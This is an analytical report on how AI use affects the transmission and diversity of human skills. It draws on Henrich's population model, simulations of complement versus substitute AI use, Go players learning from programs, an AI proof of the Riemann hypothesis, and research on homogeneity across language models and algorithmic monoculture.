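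Finally, each person may have good reasons to stop practicing a skill even if the group ends up worse off. A specialist who leaves her work to AI saves time, and she has no reason to consider whether the remaining 1,200 can keep the skill going. When the Tongan weavers wanted their technique back, they had a museum piece to work from, but a skill like diagnosing a fault would leave nothing to work from unless someone had recorded how they did it.

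## What AI adds through easier copying, stored knowledge and new discoveries

AI could make up for a loss of learners in three ways. It can teach people better, which lowers the copying loss. It can store what experts know about skills like diagnosing faults, so that later learners have something to work from. It can also discover methods that nobody has thought of. Whether better teaching is enough depends on how AI changes the copying loss and the spread in Henrich's equation.

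### When AI lowers both the loss and the spread

In the main simulation by Zhong and colleagues, 1,000 people each copied the most skilled person they could find, with a copying loss of 1 and a spread of 0.5. Using AI as a complement lowered the loss by 20 percent and the spread by 5 percent, while using it as a substitute lowered both by 50 percent. In each population, a tenth of the people used one kind of AI at the start. The others could adopt it when they met a user, and were more likely to if that user was more skilled than they were.

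Henrich's equation shows why complement use, which started out behind, overtook substitute use after 18 generations. Once everyone has adopted the same practice, skill rises by 2.74 a generation without AI and 2.76 with complement use, but only 1.37 with substitute use. The delay is probably the time substitute use took to spread.

With these settings, about four learners are enough to sustain the skill, so no population in the simulation came close to losing it. The same reductions can be applied to the harder skill from the earlier worked example, which has a loss of 8 and a spread of 1. These figures come from Henrich's equation, not from the paper:

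| Effect of AI | Critical population N\* | Change per generation, 4,000 learners | Change per generation, 1,000 learners | Learners without AI who would match 8 billion with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,670 | +0.87 | −0.52 | 8 billion |
| Complement use (loss −20%, spread −5%) | 470 | +2.03 | +0.71 | 12 billion |
| Substitute use (loss −50%, spread −50%) | 1,670 | +0.44 | −0.26 | 3.7 million |
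| Loss −20%, spread −50% | 200,000 | −1.96 | −2.66 | 330,000 |

Substitute use doesn't change N\* here, because the loss is still eight times the spread. It halves the rate of change, so 4,000 learners improve the skill more slowly and 1,000 lose it more slowly. With complement use, 1,000 learners improve a skill they would otherwise be losing. In the last row, which combines the modest teaching benefit of complement use with the smaller spread of substitute use, a field of 4,000 learners goes from slow improvement to rapid decline.

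The ratio of loss to spread therefore determines whether AI only slows a skill down or causes people to lose it. If AI lowers loss and spread by the same percentage, the number of learners needed stays the same. If it lowers spread by a larger percentage, the number rises quickly because the ratio is in the exponent.

AI can slow progress even when the skill is safe. Zhong and colleagues show that this happens when

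**Dβ / Dα > α / [β(0.577 + ln N)]**

where Dα and Dβ are the fractions by which AI reduces the loss and the spread. For the example skill, the right-hand side is about 0.90 with 4,000 learners and 0.34 with 8 billion. With 8 billion learners, then, AI slows progress if it cuts the spread by even a bit more than a third as much as it cuts the loss. Zhong and colleagues write at one point that a larger population leaves more room for substitute use, because it can afford to lose variation. That is true of the skill's survival. But their inequality and their simulations both show that larger populations lose more speed.

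If AI halved the spread and did nothing else, eight billion learners would improve a skill only as fast as about 67,000 would without AI. Halving the spread works roughly like taking the square root of the number of learners, which would give 89,000, and the constant in the equation lowers this to 67,000. That is still forty times as many learners as the example skill needs, so this calculation gives more reason to worry about slower progress than about losing the skill.

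Researchers haven't measured how much AI changes the spread of unaided skill, so nobody knows which row of the table describes real AI use. The assumption about the loss is also doubtful. In the simulation, others copy the skill a person has after using AI, but in the trials that tested people without AI, those who had let it do the work usually learned less. If letting AI do the work halves the spread and leaves the loss at 8, the example skill needs about five million learners.

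### Why people might choose the slower path

Substitute use can spread even though it slows everyone down. In the main simulation's settings, the average learner without AI ends up 0.71 below the person they copy, compared with 0.53 below with complement use and 0.36 below with substitute use. Each person does better by choosing substitute use, whatever the others do. Zhong and colleagues also used a standard method from evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy becomes more common when it does better than average, and found that substitute use took over from any starting mix.

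A few holdouts who don't use AI would help a lot, because everyone in Henrich's model copies the most skilled person. By the equation, 100 holdouts would raise skill by 1.59 a generation, while 1,000 substitute users would raise it by 1.37. But the holdouts would look less skilled than most of their neighbours, and people in the simulation copy the habits of those who do better.

Zhong and colleagues found that competition between groups is one way to keep substitute use from taking over. They divided 1,000 people into three groups, one with no AI users, one with a few complement users and one with a few substitute users. People learned skills only within their own group, but they could pick up AI habits from outsiders. When 85 percent of the encounters that could spread these habits were within the group, complement use eventually spread through all three groups. The group that relied on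 substitute use fell behind, and its members copied the habits of the more successful group. Without group boundaries, substitute use took over.

This rescue depends on strong group boundaries. When the researchers varied the strength of the boundaries over 100 runs, complement use won only if more than about 90 percent of learning was within the group. They also assumed in that test that complement use lowers the loss by 20 percent and halves the spread, which is ten times the reduction in the main simulation. Their inequality implies that complement use would then slow the improvement of any skill that was getting better. The groups did better than with substitute use, but worse than without AI.

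Boundaries this strong seem unlikely for chatbots, which spread across most countries within a couple of years. Such boundaries are more plausible for a profession that trains its own members and sets its own exams. The profession also doesn't need to wait for rival groups to fail, because it can require trainees to do some of the work themselves.

### Faster rounds, wider contact and a better teacher

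Zhong and colleagues note that AI might speed up rounds of learning. If each round took half as long, the example skill would improve as much per year with substitute use as without AI. A skill below its threshold would also decline as fast as before.

AI could also help people find better teachers, since a learner can only copy the best person she can reach. The 1,000 learners in the worst row of the table lose 2.66 in skill each generation. If AI brought them into a pool of a million, their skill would improve by 0.80 instead. Zhong and colleagues doubt that wider search would change the choice between complement and substitute use, but that search could matter a great deal to small, isolated groups.

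Czaplicka, Baumann and Rahwan (2024), in *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, modelled AI as this kind of go-between. They simulated 100 people in a social network, each with a limited amount of effort. Inventing something took 10 units, copying a neighbour took 5, and copying on an algorithm's recommendation took 1. The algorithm had access to everything anyone had invented and always recommended the most valuable next step. People who successfully copied something didn't try to invent anything in that round.

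As people used the algorithm more often, their skills became more advanced, but the population made fewer distinct inventions. The average value of what they knew was highest when they used both the algorithm and their neighbours. In the sparsest networks, where each person had about one neighbour, the best rate of algorithm use was around 70 percent. It was lower in denser networks because people already had good access to each other's inventions.

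When people relied heavily on the algorithm, the population even did better if they otherwise copied a random neighbour rather than the most successful one. A random neighbour often had nothing new to teach, so people invented something themselves, and the algorithm then passed the best inventions on to everyone. This result depends on the algorithm having immediate access to every invention. Many inventions may never reach real AI models, as the decline of public question-and-answer sites suggests.

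In both models, AI changes how people learn but is never more skilled than they are. If an AI model were instead more skilled than anyone alive and taught as well as a living expert, the best of 1,000 pupils would end up on average 0.52 below it in the example skill, and the best of 4,000 would end up 0.87 above it. If there are more than 1,670 learners (the critical population), the best pupils surpass the AI and can teach the next generation themselves, but with fewer, each generation needs the AI again.

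### Can people keep what a machine discovers?

An AI that knows more than people do is useful to human culture only if people can learn from it and pass the knowledge on. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested this with 1,155 people. Participants made ten moves through a network, gaining or losing points with each link they followed. They could reach the most valuable links, worth 400 points each, only by first accepting three losses of 50 points. Players who did this could score up to 2,650 points, compared with at most 2,000 for those who avoided losses.

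People dislike losses, and none of the 195 participants in the first generation found the better strategy. A simple learning program found it after about five minutes of training on 1,000 networks.

The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were copies of the program. In later generations, all the players were people. They saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one and practised copying that player's moves. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones. They then had to solve networks they had never seen, so they couldn't succeed by memorising a route.

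In the populations without machines, only one person in 600 discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person's generation. In 9 of the 15 populations that started with machines, at least one person used it in every later generation, long after the machines were gone. In these 15 populations, 30 to 50 percent of people understood the idea well enough to explain in writing that they were accepting losses on purpose.

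Most participants chose the demonstrator with the highest score, as Henrich's model assumes. By the last generation, every player in these populations had learned through a chain that began with a machine.

The other six populations lost the strategy within three handovers. If populations kept losing it at that rate, only about one in thirty would still have it after twenty generations, although the risk should fall once most members know it. The researchers note that larger populations protect complex discoveries better. A machine can therefore give a group knowledge it could not have reached alone, but the group still needs enough learners to keep it.

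Brinkmann and Eisenmann's team conclude that people keep a machine's discovery only if it is hard for people to find, easy enough for them to learn, and visibly better than what they already do. In pilot tests, people found the simpler strategies without help, and couldn't learn or pass on strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves. Strategies that were hard to pass on also died out in the team's simulations of 20 generations of 20 learners, especially when learners couldn't tell who was doing well. The experiment itself used a task that met all three conditions, so it shows that people can preserve a machine's discovery, but not how often real discoveries meet them.

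### Ten years of learning from Go programs

The board game Go, in which two players use stones to surround territory, provides a longer test outside the laboratory. Each game has a clear winner, and written records go back centuries. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and professionals could soon train with programs of similar strength.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used the program KataGo to rate 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play hardly changed for the first 66 years and then rose sharply. Players also began to depart from previously recorded sequences earlier in the game.

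A rating by an AI program might reward players merely for imitating AI. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found a smaller gap between human and AI moves for winners (3.43) than for losers (3.88), which is somewhat reassuring, though the difference is slight. Shin and colleagues also checked whether players had just memorised the program's moves. About 60 percent of moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these had also improved, as had players' replies just after an opponent left the program's preferred path. By move 21, 99 percent of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before, yet moves 21 to 50 also improved.

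This is good evidence that players learned something general about the early part of the game. But Shin and colleagues looked only at the first 60 moves, and a comment under the essay *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* argues that play after move 60 hasn't improved at all. The dataset paper *PGD* (2022) partly supports this claim, finding that agreement with AI rose steeply in the first 50 moves and much less later, when the AI's moves are harder to imitate. However, agreement isn't the same as quality, since a player can improve by choosing a good move that the program ranks second.

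Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured strategic tension, the degree to which the fates of separate groups of stones depend on one another, across the whole game. Professionals now leave more of this tension unresolved than they did before 2016, at a level close to that of a strong program. Human errors are still concentrated in the late middle of the game, when the programs make few. Players have apparently learned to enter more complicated positions without learning to handle them as well as AI does.

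The tension began to rise after 2008, when programs much weaker than AlphaGo were improving, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. AlphaGo therefore can't have started the rise, but it may have accelerated it.

AI also made professionals' play more alike. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied the first eight moves played in a corner of the board in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. The share of the four most popular patterns rose from 8 to 13 percent before 2017 to 37 percent afterwards. The most popular new pattern had almost never appeared before 2017. The chance that two randomly chosen patterns are the same rose from 0.005 to 0.05, so the effective number of patterns fell from about 200 to about 20.

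These findings are consistent with the rise in novelty, because players can combine the same few corner patterns into whole-board sequences that nobody has played. The new patterns were also better in that they gave the two players more equal chances.

The strongest players converged most. By 2021, ten patterns made up 67 percent of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 53 percent of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that stronger players learn more from AI because it doesn't explain its moves, and only they can work out why a move is good. By Henrich's reasoning, this could matter a lot, since other players learn from the best. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found a similar tendency in chess. Players who had received more AI feedback used a less diverse set of openings (correlation −0.59), though they chose for themselves how much feedback to get.

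Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed the first two moves of 118,348 games played since 1600. The variety of openings had been falling for decades before AlphaGo and reached its lowest point in 2012. It rose moderately when strong go programs arrived, and the sudden shift in openings around 2018 soon faded. The largest populations of players also had the least variety, as many small communities merged into a few large ones.

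Beheim and Choi's team measured different things. The main families of openings have changed little since AI arrived, but the detailed patterns in the corners have changed a lot and become more uniform. Programs trained without human games also settled on many of the openings people already used. Human players had apparently found most of the good openings over the centuries, and AI added improvements within them.

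In Go, skill rose while the variety of methods fell, at least in the corners. This fits Henrich's village, where a single excellent source can raise everyone's skill. But nobody has measured whether the spread of skill among professionals has shrunk, so the Go studies can't show whether improvement will slow later.

Professionals also have an unusually good reason to keep learning, because they must play their matches without help. According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, they now train daily by reproducing an AI program's moves. Amateurs are not always so disciplined. *We will happily disempower ourselves* (Collins, 2026) quotes the Go player Ashe Vazquez Nuñez's account of students who set out to play a normal game online, got stuck, and looked at the AI program on their second monitor.

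How a program presents its advice might matter too. Henrik Karlsson reports a claim by three researchers that players improved once the program Leela Zero showed them the reasoning behind its moves as well as the moves. If that is right, better explanations could lower the copying loss for other machine discoveries. But Karlsson isn't convinced, and the timing alone doesn't show that seeing the reasoning caused the improvement.

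### Proofs that few people can read

Mathematical proofs are a harder test. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had made with the company's AI, Claude. He released it as code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the Lean community confirmed the proof a day later, but that Alpöge released no paper explaining it in ordinary mathematical language. Written out, the proof would fill about 60,000 pages, though Alpöge said he expected most of it to be unnecessary.

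The proof clearly meets two of the three conditions from the experiment. People had failed to find one since 1859, and the computer check makes its success easy to recognise. The third condition is less clear, because few people can learn from the proof yet. Mathematicians have started trying to understand it, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes a talk on it in Cambridge that nearly overfilled the lecture theatre.

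The obstacle may be temporary. A month earlier, human experts had already unpacked an AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), which quotes a mathematician who called the implications "staggering". AI can also help when it fails. Live Science's *This is what happened with Claude and me* reports that an unsuccessful AI attempt on the Riemann hypothesis led a mathematician to a breakthrough.

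The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, so the AI proofs don't qualify. That definition seems too strict, since the theorem is now certain whether or not anyone enjoys reading the proof. But it separates two things AI can add to culture, a result that any mathematician can now use as an established fact and a method that becomes part of human skill only if people learn it.

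The same difference applies to protein structures. Brinkmann and Eisenmann's team write that people gained new intuitions from AlphaGo but use AlphaFold as a tool without having gained any. A biologist can look up a structure without getting better at predicting the next one.

There may also be less to learn from the Riemann proof than mathematicians once hoped. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador writes that the proof seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics, and compares it to the deep search that the computer Deep Blue used to win at chess. If he is right, people may not be able to use the same approach, because it depends on trying far more possibilities than a person could. Zador adds that he isn't a mathematician, and experts have had only a couple of weeks with the proof.

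If AI produces proofs faster than people can explain them, the number of people able and willing to do so will limit human mathematics. These people learn to explain proofs by struggling with problems themselves. Young mathematicians who expect AI to solve every problem may see less reason to struggle, which would leave fewer people able to understand a growing number of machine discoveries.

### A record that answers questions

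In Henrich's model, a small group loses skill because each generation can copy only the best of the previous one. If a record kept the best performance anyone had ever reached, and people could learn from it as well as from a living expert, every generation could go back to it and a bad generation would do no lasting harm. Whenever a pupil surpassed the record, the pupil's work would replace it.

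For the example skill, with a loss of 8 and a spread of 1, Henrich's assumptions then give these results:

| Learners | Change per generation when the expert is gone | Change per generation with a perfect record |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | +0.87 | +1.00 |
| 1,000 | −0.52 | +0.31 |
| 100 | −2.82 | +0.03 |

With a perfect record there is no critical population, so even 100 learners would improve the skill, although extremely slowly. This is the strongest argument that AI could offset a loss of learners, because a perfect record removes the threshold instead of just lowering it.

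Books and films already do part of this job. An AI model can do more, because a learner can describe a problem without knowing its name and ask about the step she didn't understand. The weaver who never noticed that a basket needs an odd number of upright stakes could ask why her weave keeps going wrong. A record would also have helped preserve the Levantine potter's wheel, which was lost when the few potters who used it disappeared. Records can also prevent chance losses, because someone can still find a border design that nobody copied this year.

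The history of Go shows what such recovery might look like. One opening vanished from Japanese play before 1868 and came back in the late twentieth century, when players followed it with new moves. Records of the old games had survived, but Beheim doesn't say whether players took the opening from them or rediscovered it. Other old openings remain unused, even though anyone can look them up, because players no longer think they are worth playing.

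A list of moves records everything that happens on the board in a game of Go. Most crafts have no such notation. Much of what a weaver knows is tacit. She knows how hard to pull a damp rod before it splits, but she can't fully put it into words. Learners could lose more skill by learning from a record than from a person.

Suppose the copying loss is 10 when people learn from the record and 8 when they learn from a living expert. A shrinking group would copy its best living member at first. Once that person's skill had fallen about 2 below the recorded expert's, people would learn more from the record, and the decline would stop at roughly that point. More tacit skills fall further before the record helps. If nobody can learn the skill without watching someone do it, the record is useless and Henrich's original threshold applies.

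The record also has to contain the best method. Language models tend to favour common answers, so a model may teach what most weavers do and leave out an unusual method that works better. Developers need to find out when a person has surpassed the model, but people who solve problems in private don't tell them. A learner who doesn't know that a better method exists won't ask about it.

An AI model can also make up a plausible step, and a learner who has never seen the work done properly may not notice. If the mistake makes her basket fall apart, she will find out quickly. But a mistake in preserving food or inspecting a bridge may take years to show, and by then the last people who could have spotted it may have retired.

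Knowledge stored in AI models can be lost, because companies run the most widely used models and replace them every few months. A newer version may be better on average but lack a rare technique that the old one could explain, and users usually can't go back. The company can also raise its prices, withdraw from a country or shut down. A village that had stopped weaving because the AI could explain how would then lose access to the technique as suddenly as the Levant lost its potters, and so would every other village that relied on the same model.

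A community can reduce this risk by keeping its own copy of a model, along with the books and films its answers draw on. It would still need people with enough practice to judge whether the instructions work. A group that starts again from the record alone begins with novices. In the worked example, even with a perfect record, the average pupil ends up 7.4 below the expert whose skill it preserves. The best of 1,000 such pupils would come close to her, but the best of ten would be about 5 below.

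## How diverse AI systems should be

A village that keeps its own copy of an AI model no longer depends on the company that made it. But if every village keeps a copy of the same model, they will all learn the same borders and mistakes. Moving some villages to a rival company's model would help only if it gives different answers.

### Counting models that overlap

The earlier calculation of effective sources assumed that no two models teach the same variant. The measure below drops that assumption. It is an original illustration, not a published standard.

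Pick two AI users at random. Let sᵢ be the share of users who learn from model i, and let oᵢⱼ be the chance that a user of model i and a user of model j receive the same variant. If i and j are the same model, this is the chance that the model teaches two of its users the same thing. Adding up these chances over all pairs of models, weighted by how common each pair is, gives the overall chance of a match. The effective number of sources is its inverse:

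**effective sources = 1 / Σ sᵢ sⱼ oᵢⱼ**

| Models people use | Match between two users of one model | Match between users of different models | Effective sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 10% | – | 10 |
| Five equally popular models | 10% | 8% | 12 |
| Five equally popular models | 10% | 0.1% | 48 |
| Five models, one with 60% of users and the others with 10% each | 10% | 0.1% | 25 |
| One model that repeats itself less | 2% | – | 50 |

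With five equally popular models, two users share a model one time in five. If outputs match 10 percent of the time within a model and 8 percent of the time between models, the overall chance of a match is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 8%, or 8.4 percent. That gives about 12 effective sources, compared with 10 for a single model, and even a thousand such models would give only 12.5. Adding providers does little to increase diversity unless they are independent. A single developer could provide as many effective sources as five independent ones by making its model's outputs less repetitive.

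Ecologists have a similar problem, because a meadow with ten species of grass is less diverse than one with ten unrelated species. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) describes a family of measures, introduced by Leinster and Cobbold in 2012, that count species while allowing for how similar they are. One has the same formula as the overlap measure, except that a species always matches itself completely, whereas a model can give two users different answers.

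### More companies

Nobody has measured these chances for any skill. The closest substitute is a score in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), based on 18 models' answers to 279 open-ended questions. The score is 1 if answers from different models are as alike as repeated answers from one model, and 0 if they are no more alike than pairs of answers picked at random from across all the questions. It was 0.91 when a program compared the overall meaning of whole answers, 0.81 when it matched them sentence by sentence, and 0.34 for shared wording.

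The researchers also had eight people rate 90 pairs of answers. Their ratings for meaning agreed better with the sentence-by-sentence comparison than with the whole-answer one (correlations of 0.61 and 0.42). If the sentence score carried over to the chance of a match, different models would match about 80% as often as one model matches itself. Five equally popular models would then count as about 1.2 models. By wording they would count as 2.1, but a learner's methods depend more on an answer's content than on its wording.

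Qiu and colleagues report that between 2024 and 2026, each model's responses became more similar to each other, but different models did not become more alike. The growing repetition within each model probably matters more than similarity between models, because so many people use the same assistant.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 open models with human volunteers in 13 languages. The average similarity was 0.86 between one model's repeated answers, 0.75 between different models' answers and 0.66 between different people's. Using different models instead of one therefore added about half as much variety as using different people. Models also tended to be less varied in the languages they handled best, so better models may not bring more variety.

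Switching models varies the answers more than rephrasing the question does. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, had six small language models play Scattergories, a word game in which players name, for example, a fish beginning with S, and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. He ran each model with 11 different sets of instructions, some of which asked for answers that no one else would think of. A program that grouped the results by similarity still sorted them perfectly by model.

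Models can be independent without being less accurate. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many tasks have many equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. It adds that standard training often doesn't produce this variety unless developers aim for it.

Mixing existing models can lower quality. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models for up to 50 answers to each question. They scored each set of answers by the total quality of its distinct answers, as a percentage of the best possible total. The best single model scored 23.8 percent, while picking a model at random for each question scored 18.1 percent. Picking the best model for each question would have scored 33 percent, but that requires checking every model's answers first. A program trained to guess the best model scored 26.3 percent, achieving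 about a quarter of the possible gain over the best single model.

Competition gives some companies a reason to differ from their rivals. In Raghavan's experiment, a Llama model gave a valid answer 92 percent of the time and a Phi model only 68 percent, so a lone player would choose Llama. With more players, most did better with Phi, because Llama gave few valid answers beyond its most frequent ones. Increasing Llama's randomness mainly produced more varied wrong answers. But, as in the Kaggle contests, this incentive exists only where people gain by being different.

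### Open and national models

Developers of an open-weight model publish the numbers that define it, so anyone can run it or train it further. This lets a community adapt a model to its own language. But the adapted models all start from the same one. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) lists Arabic, Greek, Persian and Polish models that developers made by training a global model further on local text. These might look like four separate sources but overlap as much as versions of a single model.

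South Korea has tried to enforce independence. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that the government eliminated two teams from its national model project in January 2026. Naver Cloud scored high enough to continue, but the government gave up this stronger competitor for a more independent one because Naver had used part of a model from the Chinese company Alibaba without retraining it. Naver argued that it had its own version of that part.

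National models can also do worse than foreign ones on questions about their own countries. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with questions about six countries, drawn from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. OpenAI's GPT-4o beat Naver's model on the Korean questions by 16 percentage points and a Thai model on the Thai questions by 27, though Alibaba's model did best on the Chinese questions. These models are now old, and the Thai one was small, so the gaps partly reflect funding and size. The study also found that developers of national models had often neglected basic safety.

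A cheaper way to get local knowledge is to ask a global model in the local language. *The Masked Advantage* tested about 80 models and found that, after allowing for their greater proficiency in English, asking in the local language almost always brought out more local knowledge. The gain is limited to what people have written down in that language, and it doesn't protect a community against losing access to the model.

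National models may be more valuable for their different outlooks than for their knowledge of local facts. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) cites studies in which models from American and Chinese companies differed on several cultural dimensions. These differences could give learners more variety, but a government that influences a national model could use it to narrow what people learn.

### One model with many answers

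*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a way to train a single model to give varied answers. During training, the model answers each question six times, each time with a different numbered role in its instructions. Another program rates the answers, and only those that meet a quality threshold, based on the original model's answers, get a bonus for differing from the most similar of the other five.

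When the researchers asked for a shade of blue 100 times, the original model named 18 different shades and the trained model named 40. The average score on seven general tests rose from 62.9 to 73.2 percent. When the researchers rewarded variety without the quality threshold, performance collapsed.

The drawbacks are easier to see in the detailed results. When the models could reason before answering, the average test score rose by only one point, and quality on one creative-writing benchmark fell from 4.9 to 3.4. The variety may also be narrower than it looks. When the researchers asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The trained model named six different books, but four had "night" in the title, including *The Night Circus* and *The Midnight Library*.

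*PRISM* (2026) reports on another training method, which produced the best creative writing of the methods compared and the most, or nearly the most, variety. So quality and variety can improve together, at least for models that start out repetitive.

This variety reaches learners only if different people get different answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* suggests that another program could rank the six answers or combine them into one. If a company did this for everyone, most users might get the same answer again. One company would still control all the roles.

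### Assistants that wait for the user's attempt

An assistant could also ask for the user's own attempt before helping. The trials that made students do the work themselves measured learning, but asking for an attempt might also increase variety. Raghavan expects long examples or personal preferences in a prompt to change a model's answers more than small changes in wording, and a user's own attempt is that kind of input.

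Such assistants take more time to use, and people in a hurry can open an ordinary chatbot instead. Complement use did poorly in the simulations by Zhong and colleagues for the same reason. These assistants are therefore most likely to stay in use where a school or employer chooses the tool. Nobody has tested whether they preserve the spread in people's unaided skill.

### When everyone picks the better tool

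People can end up worse off as a group even if each of them sensibly picks the most accurate tool. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this for two firms, each hiring one person. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, including its mistakes.

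Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57.1 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.8 percent. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire, calculated for this report with the Mallows model, one of the models of ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan discuss. In this model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor, here 0.5 for the evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm.

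| What the firm uses | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| The algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then averages 1.236, less than the 1.241 each averaged when both used their own evaluators. The loss comes from the firm that hires second, because it has to take the second name on the shared ranking. If it had its own ranking, it could usually hire its first choice, who is a better candidate on average.

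Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower. Their result shows that a shared algorithm can do harm even in normal conditions. Earlier critics had worried that it would fail when conditions changed unexpectedly.

The harm in this example is only about half a percent, and it disappears if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first 61.2 percent of the time. Later work also suggests that the loss is limited. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, cite a proof that when firms can choose between shared and independent rankings, they get at least half of the best possible total. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that shared algorithms don't seem to pose a grave risk in hiring markets of the kind it models.

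Hedden and Raghavan also reject the most common objection, that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. If the number of jobs stays the same, so does the number of people without one. They give more weight to Peng and Garg's result that many firms with independent algorithms together pick out the best candidates almost perfectly. But real algorithms make similar mistakes, which weakens this advantage. A single algorithm could also combine the information from all the separate ones. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, this combined algorithm did best, closely followed by separate algorithms, with an ordinary shared algorithm further behind.

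They doubt that anyone could build the combined algorithm in practice, since each firm would have to collect its own information first. An AI model trained on text by millions of people is a partial version of that algorithm, though its answers vary less than the text does.

Hiring also forces some variety that learning doesn't. If two firms want the same person, at least one must try somebody else, whereas a billion people can all copy the same basket border.

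### Working apart, then comparing

Hedden and Raghavan think the strongest objection to a shared algorithm is that people stop trying alternatives. They imagine people choosing one after another between two options, such as two treatments, with different success rates. Everyone picks whichever has worked better so far. If the better treatment has a few early failures, people may abandon it for good and never learn that it was better.

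They then divide the people into separate groups that see only their own results, and prove that after enough choices the combined results are more likely to identify the better option than those of one large group. If one group gets stuck on the wrong treatment one time in ten, five independent groups will all get stuck only one time in 100,000. This supports Derex and Boyd's finding that partly connected groups made discoveries that fully connected ones missed.

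The proof requires that someone see every group's results at the end, so people using AI would still have to share what they learn. In the proof, the groups also start with the same evidence. If that evidence is so misleading that each group gets stuck nine times out of ten, all five will get stuck 59 percent of the time. AI models trained on much the same text share a lot of their starting evidence, so separate groups of users may all begin with the same wrong idea.

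Hospitals in different regions could use separately developed assistants for a few years and then compare results. But some patients would get a worse treatment for longer than if the hospitals shared everything immediately. Small groups can also lose difficult skills before they have anything to exchange.

A profession might need only a minority of members to work without the usual assistant, as long as others notice when that minority finds something better. Hedden and Raghavan point out that large online platforms already experiment with options that look worse, and they cite research in which a small share of people willing to take risks explored enough for everyone.

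### The case for fewer sources

The best single source may teach better than a mixture. Go players improved even as their corner patterns became more alike, and on questions about Colombian law the best model beat the majority answer. This is a good reason to give beginners the best teacher available, but the argument is weaker for experts, because someone has to find the methods that the best model lacks.

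Using different models adds little when a question has a small, fixed set of right answers. When Liu and colleagues asked models to name things such as a country in North America, the best single model covered 96.9 percent of the answers, and choosing the best model for each question raised this only to 97.9 percent. In other cases, such as file formats or the signals pilots use, people benefit from doing the same thing. Raghavan excludes such cases and analyzes only markets where people lose by being alike.

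More developers may also be harder to oversee. Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when every decision comes from one algorithm. A regulator with a fixed budget can examine one model more thoroughly than twenty. Developers also can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. But if everyone uses a single model, any fault the regulator misses reaches everyone. A few closely inspected models from independent developers seem a better compromise than either one model or hundreds of lightly tested ones.

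### Where variety matters most

Variety is most valuable where there are many good answers, nobody yet knows the best one, and people can combine partial successes. Scientific research fits this description well. If every laboratory asks the same model what to test next, they may all work on the same few ideas. Hedden and Raghavan expect drug companies to avoid this overlap, because only one company can patent a given compound. Researchers who study neglected diseases may have less reason to spread out.

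Small crafts and local practices also need variety, because the method a model recommends most often could replace a regional one before anyone has compared the two. Too little may have been written about the regional method for later models to recover it.

When a question has one right answer, learners need sources that make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models built on the same architecture shared more errors. So for safety checks, having sources whose errors are independent matters more than how many different designs a model can suggest.

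### What developers and regulators could publish

Developers could report, for each subject, how often their models give two users the same method for a task. They could estimate this by asking each question in the different ways that real users do. An independent body could put the same questions to every major model and publish how much the answers overlap, for example with the score that Qiu and colleagues used.

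Companies would have to publish their shares of use, because outside estimates disagree widely. A breakdown by subject would be more useful than a total. Developers could also disclose which earlier model they started from and whose output they trained on, since outsiders can't easily work this out from a model's answers.

Any measure of variety should be paired with a measure of quality. Some of the smallest models that Davey and colleagues tested looked varied because they wrote nonsense in languages they couldn't handle. A developer could also raise its model's variety score by varying the wording of answers that all use the same method. To prevent this, subject experts would have to decide in advance what counts as a different method.

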